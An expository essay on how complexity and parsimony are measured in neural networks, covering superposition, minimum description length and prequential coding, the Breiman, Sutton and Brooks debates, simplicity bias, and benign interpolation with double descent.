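# Model complexity and parsimony in learned representations

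## What is being measured when a learned model is called complex?

Machine-learning systems learn by adjusting numbers until a formula fits data. Model complexity is how much the resulting model contains, and parsimony is the preference for the simpler of two accounts that fit equally well. Statisticians argued about parsimony long before neural networks became important, but the question matters more now because these networks have millions to trillions of adjustable numbers. Some researchers see this size as a drawback and think a better method would remove most of it, while others think the networks work because they are so large. The two groups often misunderstand each other because "complex" has at least five meanings, and a model can be complex in one sense and simple in another.

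### Inside a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For example, a neuron with two inputs, a and b, might compute 2a − 3b + 1 and output zero if the result is negative. The numbers 2, −3 and 1 are its parameters, or weights, which are set during training and fixed afterward. If a = 4 and b = 1, the neuron outputs 6. This output is called an activation, and it changes with the input. The pattern of activations that a network produces for an input is its representation of that input. These patterns can be long. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the language model GPT-3 begins by turning each token (a word or a piece of one) into 12,288 numbers.

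A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard example in which words are represented as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another represented royalty.

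Elhage and colleagues showed that a layer in a small network can store more features than it has neurons by representing them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. They trained networks to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them, and they varied how often each feature was active. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

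The overlap makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, a reading along its neighbour's direction is 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) instead of zero. A cutoff can filter that out. If the features on both sides are on at once, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and is harder to filter out, so the arrangement helps only when features are rarely on. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room, because although only n directions can be perpendicular to one another in n dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

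Elhage and colleagues worked with toy models, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Still, their result complicates measuring complexity by counting parts, because the number of neurons doesn't give the number of features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes the number of features that models use as poorly understood. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) ranks four quantities, each far larger than the last: active features, neurons, features, and possible patterns of active features, so the same layer can be small or enormous depending on which is counted.

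### Five meanings of "complex"

The crudest measure is the number of parameters. It is easy to obtain, and it ignores what the parameters do.

Capacity is how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary data. It is a property of the class, not of any one model, so it doesn't change when training picks a model from the class. Capacity often rises with the number of parameters, but it need not. The rule "answer yes when sin(wx) is positive" has only one parameter, w. Yet by adjusting w, it can produce any pattern of yes and no on an arbitrarily large set of suitably chosen points x.

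The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in a fixed programming language. For a learned model, the object is the function itself, meaning the full list of inputs and their outputs, regardless of how the model computes the outputs. No general procedure can compute this length. One can only find a program that outputs the list and conclude that the shortest such program is no longer.

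The description length of the trained weights is the number of bits needed to write them down in a stated code. This number depends heavily on the code. A million weights at 16 bits each take 16 million bits in the plainest code, but if most of the weights are zero, a code with a very short symbol for zero needs far fewer bits. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) is to add the bits needed to describe the data given the model, and choose the model with the smallest total.

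Complexity can also mean the length of the explanation one person would have to write for another to understand what the model computes, or how it does so. This length depends on how much of the model's behaviour the explanation has to cover and on what the reader already knows.

These measures give different results for a function small enough to write out in full. Ten-bit parity takes a string of ten zeros and ones and returns 1 if the number of ones is odd, and 0 otherwise. There are 2^10 = 1,024 such strings, so a lookup table for parity needs 1,024 one-bit entries. The Python expression `sum(x)%2` computes the same function in eight characters, or 64 bits, not counting the Python interpreter. For 20-bit parity, the table needs 1,048,576 entries, while the expression stays the same.

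If the 1,024 entries are filled with coin flips instead, the table is the same size and comes from the same class, which can represent all 2^1,024 functions on ten bits. But there is almost certainly no short program for it. Fewer than 2^1,014 programs are shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one coin-flip table in a thousand can have such a program.

A small neural network can also compute parity. It has ten hidden neurons that each add up the ten input bits. The first switches on if the total is at least one, the second if it is at least two, and so on up to ten. The output neuron alternately adds and subtracts their outputs, starting by adding the first, and switches on if the result exceeds one half. A string with s ones turns on the first s hidden neurons, so the alternating sum is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. The network has 121 parameters, which take up 1,936 bits at 16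 bits each. It has about an eighth as many parameters as the table but nearly twice as many bits.

| | Parity table | Coin-flip table | Parity network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,024 | 1,024 | 121 |
| Functions the class can represent | all 2^1,024 | all 2^1,024 | fewer than 2^880 |
| Shortest program for the function | at most 64 bits | almost always 1,014 bits or more | at most 64 bits |
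| Bits in the weights, plain code | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,936 |
| Explanation | one sentence | the whole table | a short paragraph |

(The network's capacity figure follows from a count: a single on-off neuron can realise fewer than 2^80 functions of ten bits, and there are eleven neurons.)

The parity table and the parity network compute the same function, so their program lengths are equal by definition, however wasteful the implementation. Their explanations differ because an account of how the network works has to cover more than an account of what it outputs. This network is also tidy because a person chose its weights. Training might arrive at the same function through uneven weights that partly cancel, which nobody could summarise in a paragraph. That network could correctly be called simple by its program length and complex by the length of its explanation.

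### The case for simple models, and Breiman's objection

Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the explanation that assumes less, gained a practical justification in statistics because a model with many parameters can fit the noise in a small sample and then predict badly. The statistician Bradley Efron described the classical theory as needing a fairly high ratio of data points to unknown parameters, and said that good experimental design kept statisticians from ever facing 100 data points and 50 parameters. David Cox, also a statistician, warned of "severe hidden penalties for overelaboration".

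Both were replying to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Statisticians in the first culture assume that a particular random process generated the data and estimate its parameters. Those in the second treat the mechanism as unknown and look for whatever algorithm predicts best. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and himself in the second.

Breiman's evidence on simplicity came from decision trees, which classify a case by a sequence of questions that is easy to follow. He compared single trees with random forests, in which many trees, each grown with some randomness, vote on the answer. Forests reduced the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on letter recognition and from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He concluded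 that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" in prediction, which he called the Occam dilemma, and advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand the reasons.

It does not hold everywhere. On Breiman's own diabetes data, the forest reduced the error only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Cynthia Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that small models do about as well as opaque ones on most tables of noisy data, where the same inputs can go with different outcomes. She thinks Breiman missed this because he built his trees with a 1984 method that chose questions by rule of thumb and never searched for the best tree. She grants that very complex networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to an absence of noise, since a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. That explanation seems doubtful for language, because a half-finished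 sentence can continue in many ways. But her observation that the gains from complexity depend heavily on the task fits Breiman's numbers as well as her own.

The two also mean different things by "simple". Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card, which is a measure of explanation length. Counting parameters can give the opposite ranking. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac and also replied to Breiman, reported that a scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin cites this as a win for interpretable models. But by Hoadley's count, the segmented scorecards the firm had long been building used about 10,000 derived variables. Clients could follow them because each variable added its points separately.

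### What Sutton claims, and what Brooks answers

*The Bitter Lesson* (Richard Sutton, 2019) calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", the best-known phrase on the other side. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward, argues from history. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers put their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, overtook those programs. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because these belong to an outside world of endless complexity. Designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

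This is advice about what to build in by hand. Sutton favours a short program for the learner, since search and learning take little code, and expects the learned model to contain many bits, which have to come from the data. He does not claim that a network with more parameters beats a smaller one that performs equally well, or that nobody could shorten the description of a trained network. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) distinguishes two readings of the essay. Sutton's text contains only the "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge, and not the "hard" one, that scale is all anyone needs.

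In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel raised the popular view that the essay vindicates large language models. Sutton answered that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He has also called them a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

The essay also oversimplifies the history. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, searched some 200 million positions a second. But Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that it judged those positions by roughly 8,000 properties, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. AlphaZero later learned the game from the rules alone, so Sutton's trend holds, at least for chess. Nielsen complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

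Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that these systems still rely on human ingenuity, which has moved into designing the network, the training procedure and the labelled data. His main example was the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so that it processes a cat in the corner the same way as a cat in the middle. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights, while separate filters for every position in a 100-by-100 image would need about 90,000. Brooks also wanted to count all the resources these systems use, including power. By his figures, a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts and a human brain uses 20. In 2025 he extended the argument to speech recognition and language models. Speech recognition starts from signal processing that engineers developed for human listeners. For language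 models, engineers design a separate step that breaks text into tokens before the main training starts, though software picks the tokens themselves from statistics of the text.

Brooks has the stronger argument about convolution. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks build in convolution "and certain kinds of invariances", and an invariance is a symmetry, one of the things he says to leave out. The line between method and content is less clear than Sutton's argument requires. But Brooks's reply is about where human design goes and what resources it takes, and it gives no reason to think that what a network learns behind its hand-built front end is simple.

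### The questions for the evidence

"Simpler is better" and "minds are irredeemably complex" are too broad to test by experiment, but narrower questions are more tractable. One is whether complexity, in any of its senses, predicts how well a model will do on new data. Classical statistics led people to expect poor predictions once parameters outnumber data points, yet large networks often predict well anyway. Another is how many bits any model needs to do a task such as language well, even with the most efficient encoding. If the task has a long tail of rare cases that together make up a large share of it, there may be a minimum that no method can go below. Two more are how much of a trained network researchers can delete before it performs worse, and what the drawbacks are of training one that is simple from the start.

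Complexity can also describe the mechanism that training produces. A network that computes parity correctly on all 1,024 strings might contain something like the one-line rule or something like the table. Both give the same outputs, so researchers have to examine the weights and activations to tell which it contains. They must then decide how long an explanation they will accept and how much of the network's performance it has to account for.

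## How does minimum description length weigh complexity against fit?

Parsimony is enough to choose between two models only when they fit equally well. Usually the more complex model fits better, so we have to decide how much improvement in fit justifies the extra complexity. The minimum description length principle measures both complexity and misfit in bits, so we can add them.

### From shortest programs to a usable principle

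In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the shortest-program measure now called Kolmogorov complexity. Peter Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004), illustrates the idea with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so like the parity table it has a very short program. The second comes from tossing a fair coin and, like the coin-flip table, almost certainly has no such program. The third is also random but has about four times as many zeros as ones, a weaker regularity that allows a description between the other two in length.

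Tom Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives more probability to strings with shorter programs and predicts the next symbol accordingly. Each extra bit of program halves the weight. No computer can carry this out in full, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a 5,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then use that program to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But the longer program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

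In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into a statistical method. The number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the assumed model, so he chose the model that made this number smallest. This determined both how many parameters to use and their values. Rissanen drew on Kolmogorov's work. Chris Wallace and his colleagues had been developing a closely related method, minimum message length, since 1968.

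Practical versions of MDL replace the general-purpose programming language with a narrower code, such as one for polynomials with coefficients to a stated precision. The shortest description in such a code can always be computed, though the code misses some regularities. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but a code built for polynomials would treat them as noise.

### Why a code length is a negative log probability

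In its original form, the two-part code, MDL minimises this total for a model M and a data set D:

L(M) + L(D | M)

If the model assigns probabilities to possible data, the second part has length −log₂ P(D | M). This is because a reader must be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. The code a = 0, b = 10, c = 11 meets this condition. If c were 01 instead, the message 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

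If we produce an endless string of bits by tossing a fair coin, the string starts with a particular codeword of length L with probability 2^−L. It can't start with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. A one-bit codeword therefore uses up half of the total, and a two-bit codeword uses up a quarter. Since probabilities also add up to 1, we can match every code to a probability distribution by setting P = 2^−L, or equivalently L = −log₂ P. Conversely, every distribution has a code whose lengths are −log₂ P, rounded up. Ignoring the rounding, no other code is shorter on average if the data follow that distribution.

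Grünwald's third string shows how the two parts add up. Suppose exactly 2,000 of its 10,000 symbols are ones. A model that assigns probability 0.8 to zeros and 0.2 to ones needs 0.32 bits for each zero and 2.32 bits for each one, or about 7,219 bits altogether. Specifying the model by the number of ones takes another 14 bits. The total is 7,233 bits, compared with 10,000 for writing the string out.

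Even those 14 bits are more than necessary. Ten thousand random symbols determine the underlying proportion only to within about half a percentage point, and seven bits are enough for that precision. In general, for a well-behaved statistical model and n data points, each parameter needs only about ½ log₂ n bits, because any further digits would mostly describe noise.

Training a neural network to predict labels usually means minimising its cross-entropy loss, the sum of the negative log probabilities it gives to the correct labels. Ordinary training therefore already reduces L(D | M), the second term in MDL's sum, and MDL adds the length of the model's description.

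A code for models also corresponds to a probability distribution over models. Minimising the two-part sum is therefore the same as maximising P(M) × P(D | M), so the model with the shortest description is the one a Bayesian statistician with those prior probabilities would find most probable. Rissanen rejected this interpretation because he thought it was a mistake to assume that any of the candidate models had generated the data. But because the two calculations are equivalent, choosing a code still amounts to making assumptions about which models to expect.

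### When the complex model has the shorter description

Suppose model A takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.10 bits more per example than the best possible predictor. Model B takes 10,000 bits to describe and uses only 0.01 extra bits per example. Any randomness that no predictor could remove adds the same number of bits to both totals, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Examples | Model A (bits) | Model B (bits) |
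|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 10,010 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 110,000 | 11,100 | 11,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,100 | 20,000 |

B takes 9,900 more bits to state than A but saves 0.09 bits on each example, so the totals are equal at 9,900 / 0.09 = 110,000 examples. With more examples than that, B is the better model under MDL, even though it is a hundred times longer.

Grünwald argues that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that the world is simple. He is replying to the computer scientist Geoffrey Webb, who asked, "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Grünwald's example is data that follow an exponential curve with added noise. Every polynomial model of these data is wrong, because no polynomial equals an exponential. With few data points, MDL selects a low-degree polynomial. As the number of points grows, it selects higher-degree polynomials that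 fit the curve more closely.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between MDL and Sutton's view that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. Under MDL, a more complex model is worse only if describing it takes more extra bits than it saves in describing the data. If the world has endless detail and a learner sees a great deal of it, the shortest description of what it has seen may well include an enormous model.

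### How to measure the description length of a network

Taken literally, the two-part code seems to rule out neural networks. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier imagine that Alice and Bob have the same images, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits without a model, or 166,000 bits in total. A network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, nearly 200 times as much, before Alice sends any labels. Even at ½ log₂ n bits per weight, with n = 50,000, the network would take 7.8 million bits.

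In 1993, Hinton and van Camp proposed a better code in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They added random noise to each weight during training. The more a weight can change without ruining the predictions, the less precisely Alice has to state it. More noise shortens the description of the weights but makes the predictions worse, so their method adjusts the noise for each weight to find the best trade-off. They argued that networks do well on new data when the weights contain much less information than the outputs of the training cases.

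For example, suppose Alice and Bob agree in advance on a broad bell curve for each weight, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Training then finds a narrower bell curve within which the network still predicts well. The weight's description length in bits is the average of log₂(q/p) over the narrow curve, where q is the height of the narrow curve and p the height of the broad one. If the narrow curve is also centred on zero and has a standard deviation of 0.001, the description length is 9.2 bits. At 0.1 it is 2.6 bits, and if the weight can range over the whole broad curve without making predictions worse, it is zero.

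That formula gives fewer bits than Alice seems to send, because she has to send an actual value for each weight and not a curve. Honkela and Valpola, in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (2004), credit the solution to Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp after him. Alice picks each value at random from the narrow curve, using the bits of another message meant for Bob to make the random choices. Once Bob has all the labels, he can rerun the training, reconstruct the narrow curve and work out which bits she used. He gets the other message without her sending any more bits, so Alice can subtract its length from the number of bits she sent for the weights.

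Prequential coding, which Rissanen brought into MDL in 1984, avoids sending weights. Suppose the data are a string of 1,000 ones, and the predictor is much simpler than a network. After seeing k ones in a row, it gives the next symbol a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2) of being a one. This probability starts at 1/2, then rises to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The product of these probabilities over the whole string is 1/1,001, so encoding the string takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. A predictor that started with the final probability of 1,001/1,002 would need only 1.4 bits. The other 8.5 bits are needed because the first predictor has to learn that the string is all ones, which Alice never states separately.

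For a network, Alice and Bob start with the same untrained weights, training procedure and random seed. Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed, and both train on them. She encodes the next batch using the trained network's predictions, Bob decodes it with his identical copy, and they retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until she has sent all the labels. The description length is the sum of the prediction errors across batches, in bits. A model is simple by this measure if the learner needs few examples to learn it.

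*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme to estimate how much a network has learned. The estimate is the prequential total minus the code length the finished network would need for the same number of fresh examples. It is near zero when the labels are random, because the network has learned nothing that helps with new cases. It can be negative if the network trains so long that it gets worse at predicting new data.

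### What Blier and Ollivier measured

Blier and Ollivier compared these codes on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They used other groups' published results for the codes that explicitly encode the weights. Those rows, marked "over", leave out the bits needed to encode the labels.

| Code | MNIST (thousand bits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (thousand bits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
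|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(For noisy weights, the paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table: 24,100 bits and 95.5% on MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ranking is the same either way.)

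The prequential code needed 0.07 bits per MNIST label and 0.91 bits per CIFAR-10 label, compared with 3.32 for a code without a model. Both prequential figures include the extra bits needed while the network was still learning. Blier and Ollivier concluded that having many parameters does not prevent compression. The noisy-weight code compressed the labels much less, although its training explicitly minimises the code length, and it gave its shortest codes with smaller networks that classified less accurately. They could not say why, but one possibility is that a separate bell curve for each weight poorly approximates the range of weights that would work.

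The random-subspace row also suggests that two-part codes did badly partly because of how people encoded the weights. In that method, Alice and Bob use a shared random seed to pick a small set of directions in which the weights may move, and Alice sends only the distances along them. On MNIST, 290 numbers at 32 bits each were enough for 90% accuracy. If the network gets about 90% of the training labels right, correcting its mistakes takes at most about 47,000 more bits. The total is then about 56,000 bits, well below the 199,000 needed without a model. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives about 184,000 bits, slightly worse than using no model.

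These tests date from 2018 and used small images. The noisy-weight and prequential figures are only upper limits on the shortest description, and a better code might be far shorter. A known weakness of the prequential code is that a large network may predict badly while it has little data, and those early errors stay in the total. On CIFAR-10, the best network was already encoding new labels in fewer bits than the no-model code after 1,000 images, but its running total did not catch up until 5,000. Switching between models as the data grow reduces this penalty.

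### Do networks choose the shortest description?

Ordinary training doesn't force a network to follow MDL, but researchers have often observed that it tends to find simple functions among the many that fit the data. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tests whether MDL can predict which function a network will learn from a given amount of data.

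They assumed that a learner with N examples chooses the model p with the smallest value of

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of bits it wastes per label, compared with the true probabilities. This is the sum from the example of models A and B. As N grows, the second term matters more and the learner should switch to models that are harder to describe but predict better.

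The task was a version of Colored MNIST, in which a network has to say whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In one, the low label went with green and the high label with red, and in the other the colours were reversed. Digit shape was the robust feature, since it had the same relationship to the label in both environments.

In the first set-up, three quarters of the images came from one environment. A network could therefore get 75% of the labels right from colour alone, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. Shape could predict every label, but it takes longer to learn.

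In the second set-up the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a network that used only shape to 85% accuracy and left it with at least 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. They gave each image a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels chosen from 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out the environment from the watermark and then the label from the colour. It would get even the flipped labels right, because the colours were based on the labels after flipping.

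To estimate L(p) for each feature, they shuffled everything else in the images so that only that feature was useful, then trained networks on growing amounts of this data. They added up the prediction errors above the final error rate, as in prequential coding. From these estimates, they calculated the dataset size at which the shortest description should switch from using one feature to using another. Separately, they trained networks on the normal images and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature across the test set.

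The networks switched close to the predicted sizes. In the first set-up they relied on colour and then on shape, and in the second they relied on shape and then on the watermark. Across all the variations Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when the colour rule was less reliable, and they relied on shape for longer when there were more watermark patterns. The main discrepancy was that the networks shifted gradually and used both features for a while, whereas the calculation allowed only one at a time.

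The result is less independent of the networks than it may sound, because Marty and colleagues measured the description lengths by training the same kind of network that they were trying to predict. They found that the speed at which a network learns each feature separately and how well each feature predicts together determine which one it uses when both are available. This finding is useful and could have turned out false, but it doesn't show that networks minimise description length in a code chosen without reference to networks. The evidence also comes from one small architecture, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, because the method requires training many networks from scratch.

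The experiments explain how both too little and too much data can make a network less robust. With too little, the network uses a shortcut such as colour, and fails when the mix of environments changes. In a photograph, the shortcut might be the water behind a water bird. With too much, memorising details of the training environments, such as watermarks, becomes worthwhile, and the network fails in a new environment where the patterns are different. In the second set-up, reliance on digit shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes. Both solutions are correct by the standard of MDL, because each is the shortest description of the data the network was given. More data or more varied environments can correct reliance on a shortcut, but more data of the same kind makes the memorisation problem worse. Marty and colleagues demonstrated the two limits in separate set-ups, so it is unknown how wide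 the safe range between them would be on a realistic task.

### The choice of language

The most serious objection to MDL is that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. The eight-character program for parity is short partly because Python has a built-in function for sums and a symbol for remainders. The program would be longer in a language without them, and one could invent a language in which parity is a single character.

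The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x

where K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in the two languages. The proof is short. Anyone can turn a program in B into a program in A by putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it. So K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of that interpreter, and the same argument works with A and B swapped. The constant is the length of the longer interpreter, and it doesn't depend on x.

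A fixed constant becomes negligible for a long enough string, but it can be larger than everything else for a short one. Suppose the interpreter takes 50,000 bits. If the table for ten-bit parity has a complexity of 64 bits in one language, the theorem guarantees a complexity of at most 50,064 bits in the other. But writing out the whole table takes only 1,024 bits plus a short instruction to print it, so the bound doesn't show whether parity looks simple or random in the second language.

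The constant also affects the choice between models. Suppose the shortest programs for models A and B are 100 and 10,000 bits long in one language, and that using another language can change each length by up to 1,000 bits. B could then become the better choice anywhere from about 88,000 to 122,000 examples. If each length can change by up to 10,000 bits, B might be the better choice from the first example, or only after about 222,000.

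Sterkenburg points out that if one fixes two languages first, the two complexities per symbol converge as strings get longer, but if one fixes the string first, one can pick languages that make the difference as large as one likes. Choosing the code before seeing the data prevents that kind of cheating but leaves many reasonable codes to choose from. Sterkenburg adds that every predictor corresponds to some code, so every predictor is simple in some language. The claim that neural networks prefer simple functions therefore means little unless one specifies the code used to measure simplicity.

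Rissanen's later work removes the arbitrary choice in some cases. "Refined" MDL, as Grünwald calls it, replaces the description length of one particular model with a penalty for the whole class of models. The penalty is calculated by finding the highest probability that any model in the class gives to each possible data set, adding these probabilities and taking the logarithm. For two coin tosses and a class containing coins of every bias, the highest probabilities are 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails and 1/4 for each of the two mixed results. They add up to 2.5, which gives a penalty of 1.3 bits. A class containing only the fair coin gives each of the four results a probability of 1/4, so the sum is 1 and the penalty is zero.

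This cost depends on what the class can fit, not on how its models are written down, so it can differ between classes with the same number of parameters. Grünwald describes two formulas from psychophysics, y = ax^b and y = a ln(x + b), each with two parameters, which relate a physical quantity such as light intensity to how strong it seems. When researchers generated noisy four-point samples from the second formula, the first fitted better in 67% of trials because it can fit more patterns. Refined MDL gives the first formula a higher cost for this flexibility.

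The method does not work well for large networks. The sum for CIFAR-10 would run over 10^50,000 possible labellings, with a separate search for the best weights in each. Even if someone could compute it, the result would be unhelpful because convolutional networks can fit random labels perfectly, as Blier and Ollivier note. The highest probability for every labelling would therefore be close to 1, and the complexity penalty would be about 166,000 bits, as many as it takes to send the labels with no model. The penalty measures the capacity of the whole class, so a class that can fit any labels has the same penalty even when training on real labels finds a network that predicts well.

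Prequential coding gives that credit because it scores the learner's actual predictions, but the code length then depends on the choice of learner instead of the choice of language. It leaves out the training procedure and the architecture, including the convolution that Brooks counted as human design, because Alice and Bob already share them. Blier and Ollivier got a shorter code from the same basic architecture when they added two standard training techniques, one of which supplies altered copies of the images. Pretraining the network on other data can change the result much more. Marty and colleagues expect it to reduce the number of bits needed to learn complex features, because the starting weights already contain much of the information. In their first set-up, a network that had already seen millions of handwritten digits might use shape from the start and skip the colour stage, although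 the digits would be no simpler than before.

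## Why can a model with more parameters than data points still predict well?

Classical statistics has trouble with large networks for much the same reason that refined MDL does. Its guarantees depend on what a whole class of models can fit, not on the one model that training finds.

### The classical account

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces statistical learning theory with the example of tasting some mangoes and using their colour and softness to predict whether other mangoes are good. Each mango is a point in a square, and a model marks part of the square as good. The model's training error is the share of tasted mangoes it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new one wrong. The difference between these errors is the generalisation gap. The theory assumes that all the mangoes, tasted and new, are independent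 draws from the same source.

If we fix one model before tasting n mangoes, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). With 1,000 mangoes, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true error is at most 3.9 percentage points above the training error. If we choose the model after tasting, we might pick one that fits by luck. With N candidates, the probability that at least one has such a gap is at most N times as large. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

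true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a million candidates and 1,000 mangoes, the margin is 9.2 points. This kind of guarantee, called uniform convergence, covers all the candidates at once, so it holds however we choose among them. But if the candidates are all 2^1,024 functions of ten bits, 1,000 examples give a margin of 60 points, which is useless because guessing by coin flip is wrong only 50% of the time.

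Infinitely many straight lines could divide the square, so we can't measure their capacity by counting them. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Lines can split three mangoes in all eight ways if the mangoes aren't in a row, but they can't split any four in all 16, so their VC dimension is 3. The class of polynomial boundaries with no limit on degree has infinite VC dimension, as does the one-parameter sine rule. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A lower VC dimension gives a smaller margin.

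A class can also have too little capacity. If good mangoes are neither hard nor mushy, every straight line will misclassify many mangoes, which is called underfitting. Vapnik's remedy, structural risk minimisation, starts with a series of classes of increasing capacity and chooses the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the capacity of its class. This trades fit for simplicity much as MDL does. It also leads us to expect test error (the error on examples kept out of training) to follow a U-shaped curve, falling as capacity grows and then rising as the model starts to fit noise.

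Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, as Grünwald does about MDL, that this argument doesn't assume the world is simple. Small hypothesis classes are safer only because they offer fewer chances for a hypothesis to fit the data by luck.

### The experiments that did not fit

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones and trained popular networks on them. The random labels had no relation to the images, yet the networks fitted them almost perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks had low error on both the training and test data.

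Networks trained on random labels reached near-zero training error. This counts against the explanation that training reaches only a small part of what a network could represent, and that this part has low capacity. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, if that were so, the training error on random labels would have stayed close to the true error, which is necessarily high.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common methods for reducing overfitting: adding altered copies of the images, pulling the weights towards zero (weight decay) and disabling random neurons during training (dropout). Test accuracy fell slightly but stayed good, so explicitly trading fit for simplicity couldn't be the main reason the networks predicted well, either.

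If noise randomly flips 15% of yes-or-no labels, even the best possible model disagrees with 15% of new labels. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its error on new data is at least 15 percentage points, however many examples it trains on. No theorem can guarantee a smaller gap for it. But such a network may still predict nearly as well as possible. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation, where interpolation means fitting the training data perfectly.

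In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues tested neural networks, decision trees and combinations of models at increasing capacities. Test error first followed the classical U, falling and then rising as the models became just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. It then fell again in larger models, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent, and others later found examples from decades earlier. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several of these methods the U returns if model size is measured by the effective number of parameters, but they did not address deep networks.

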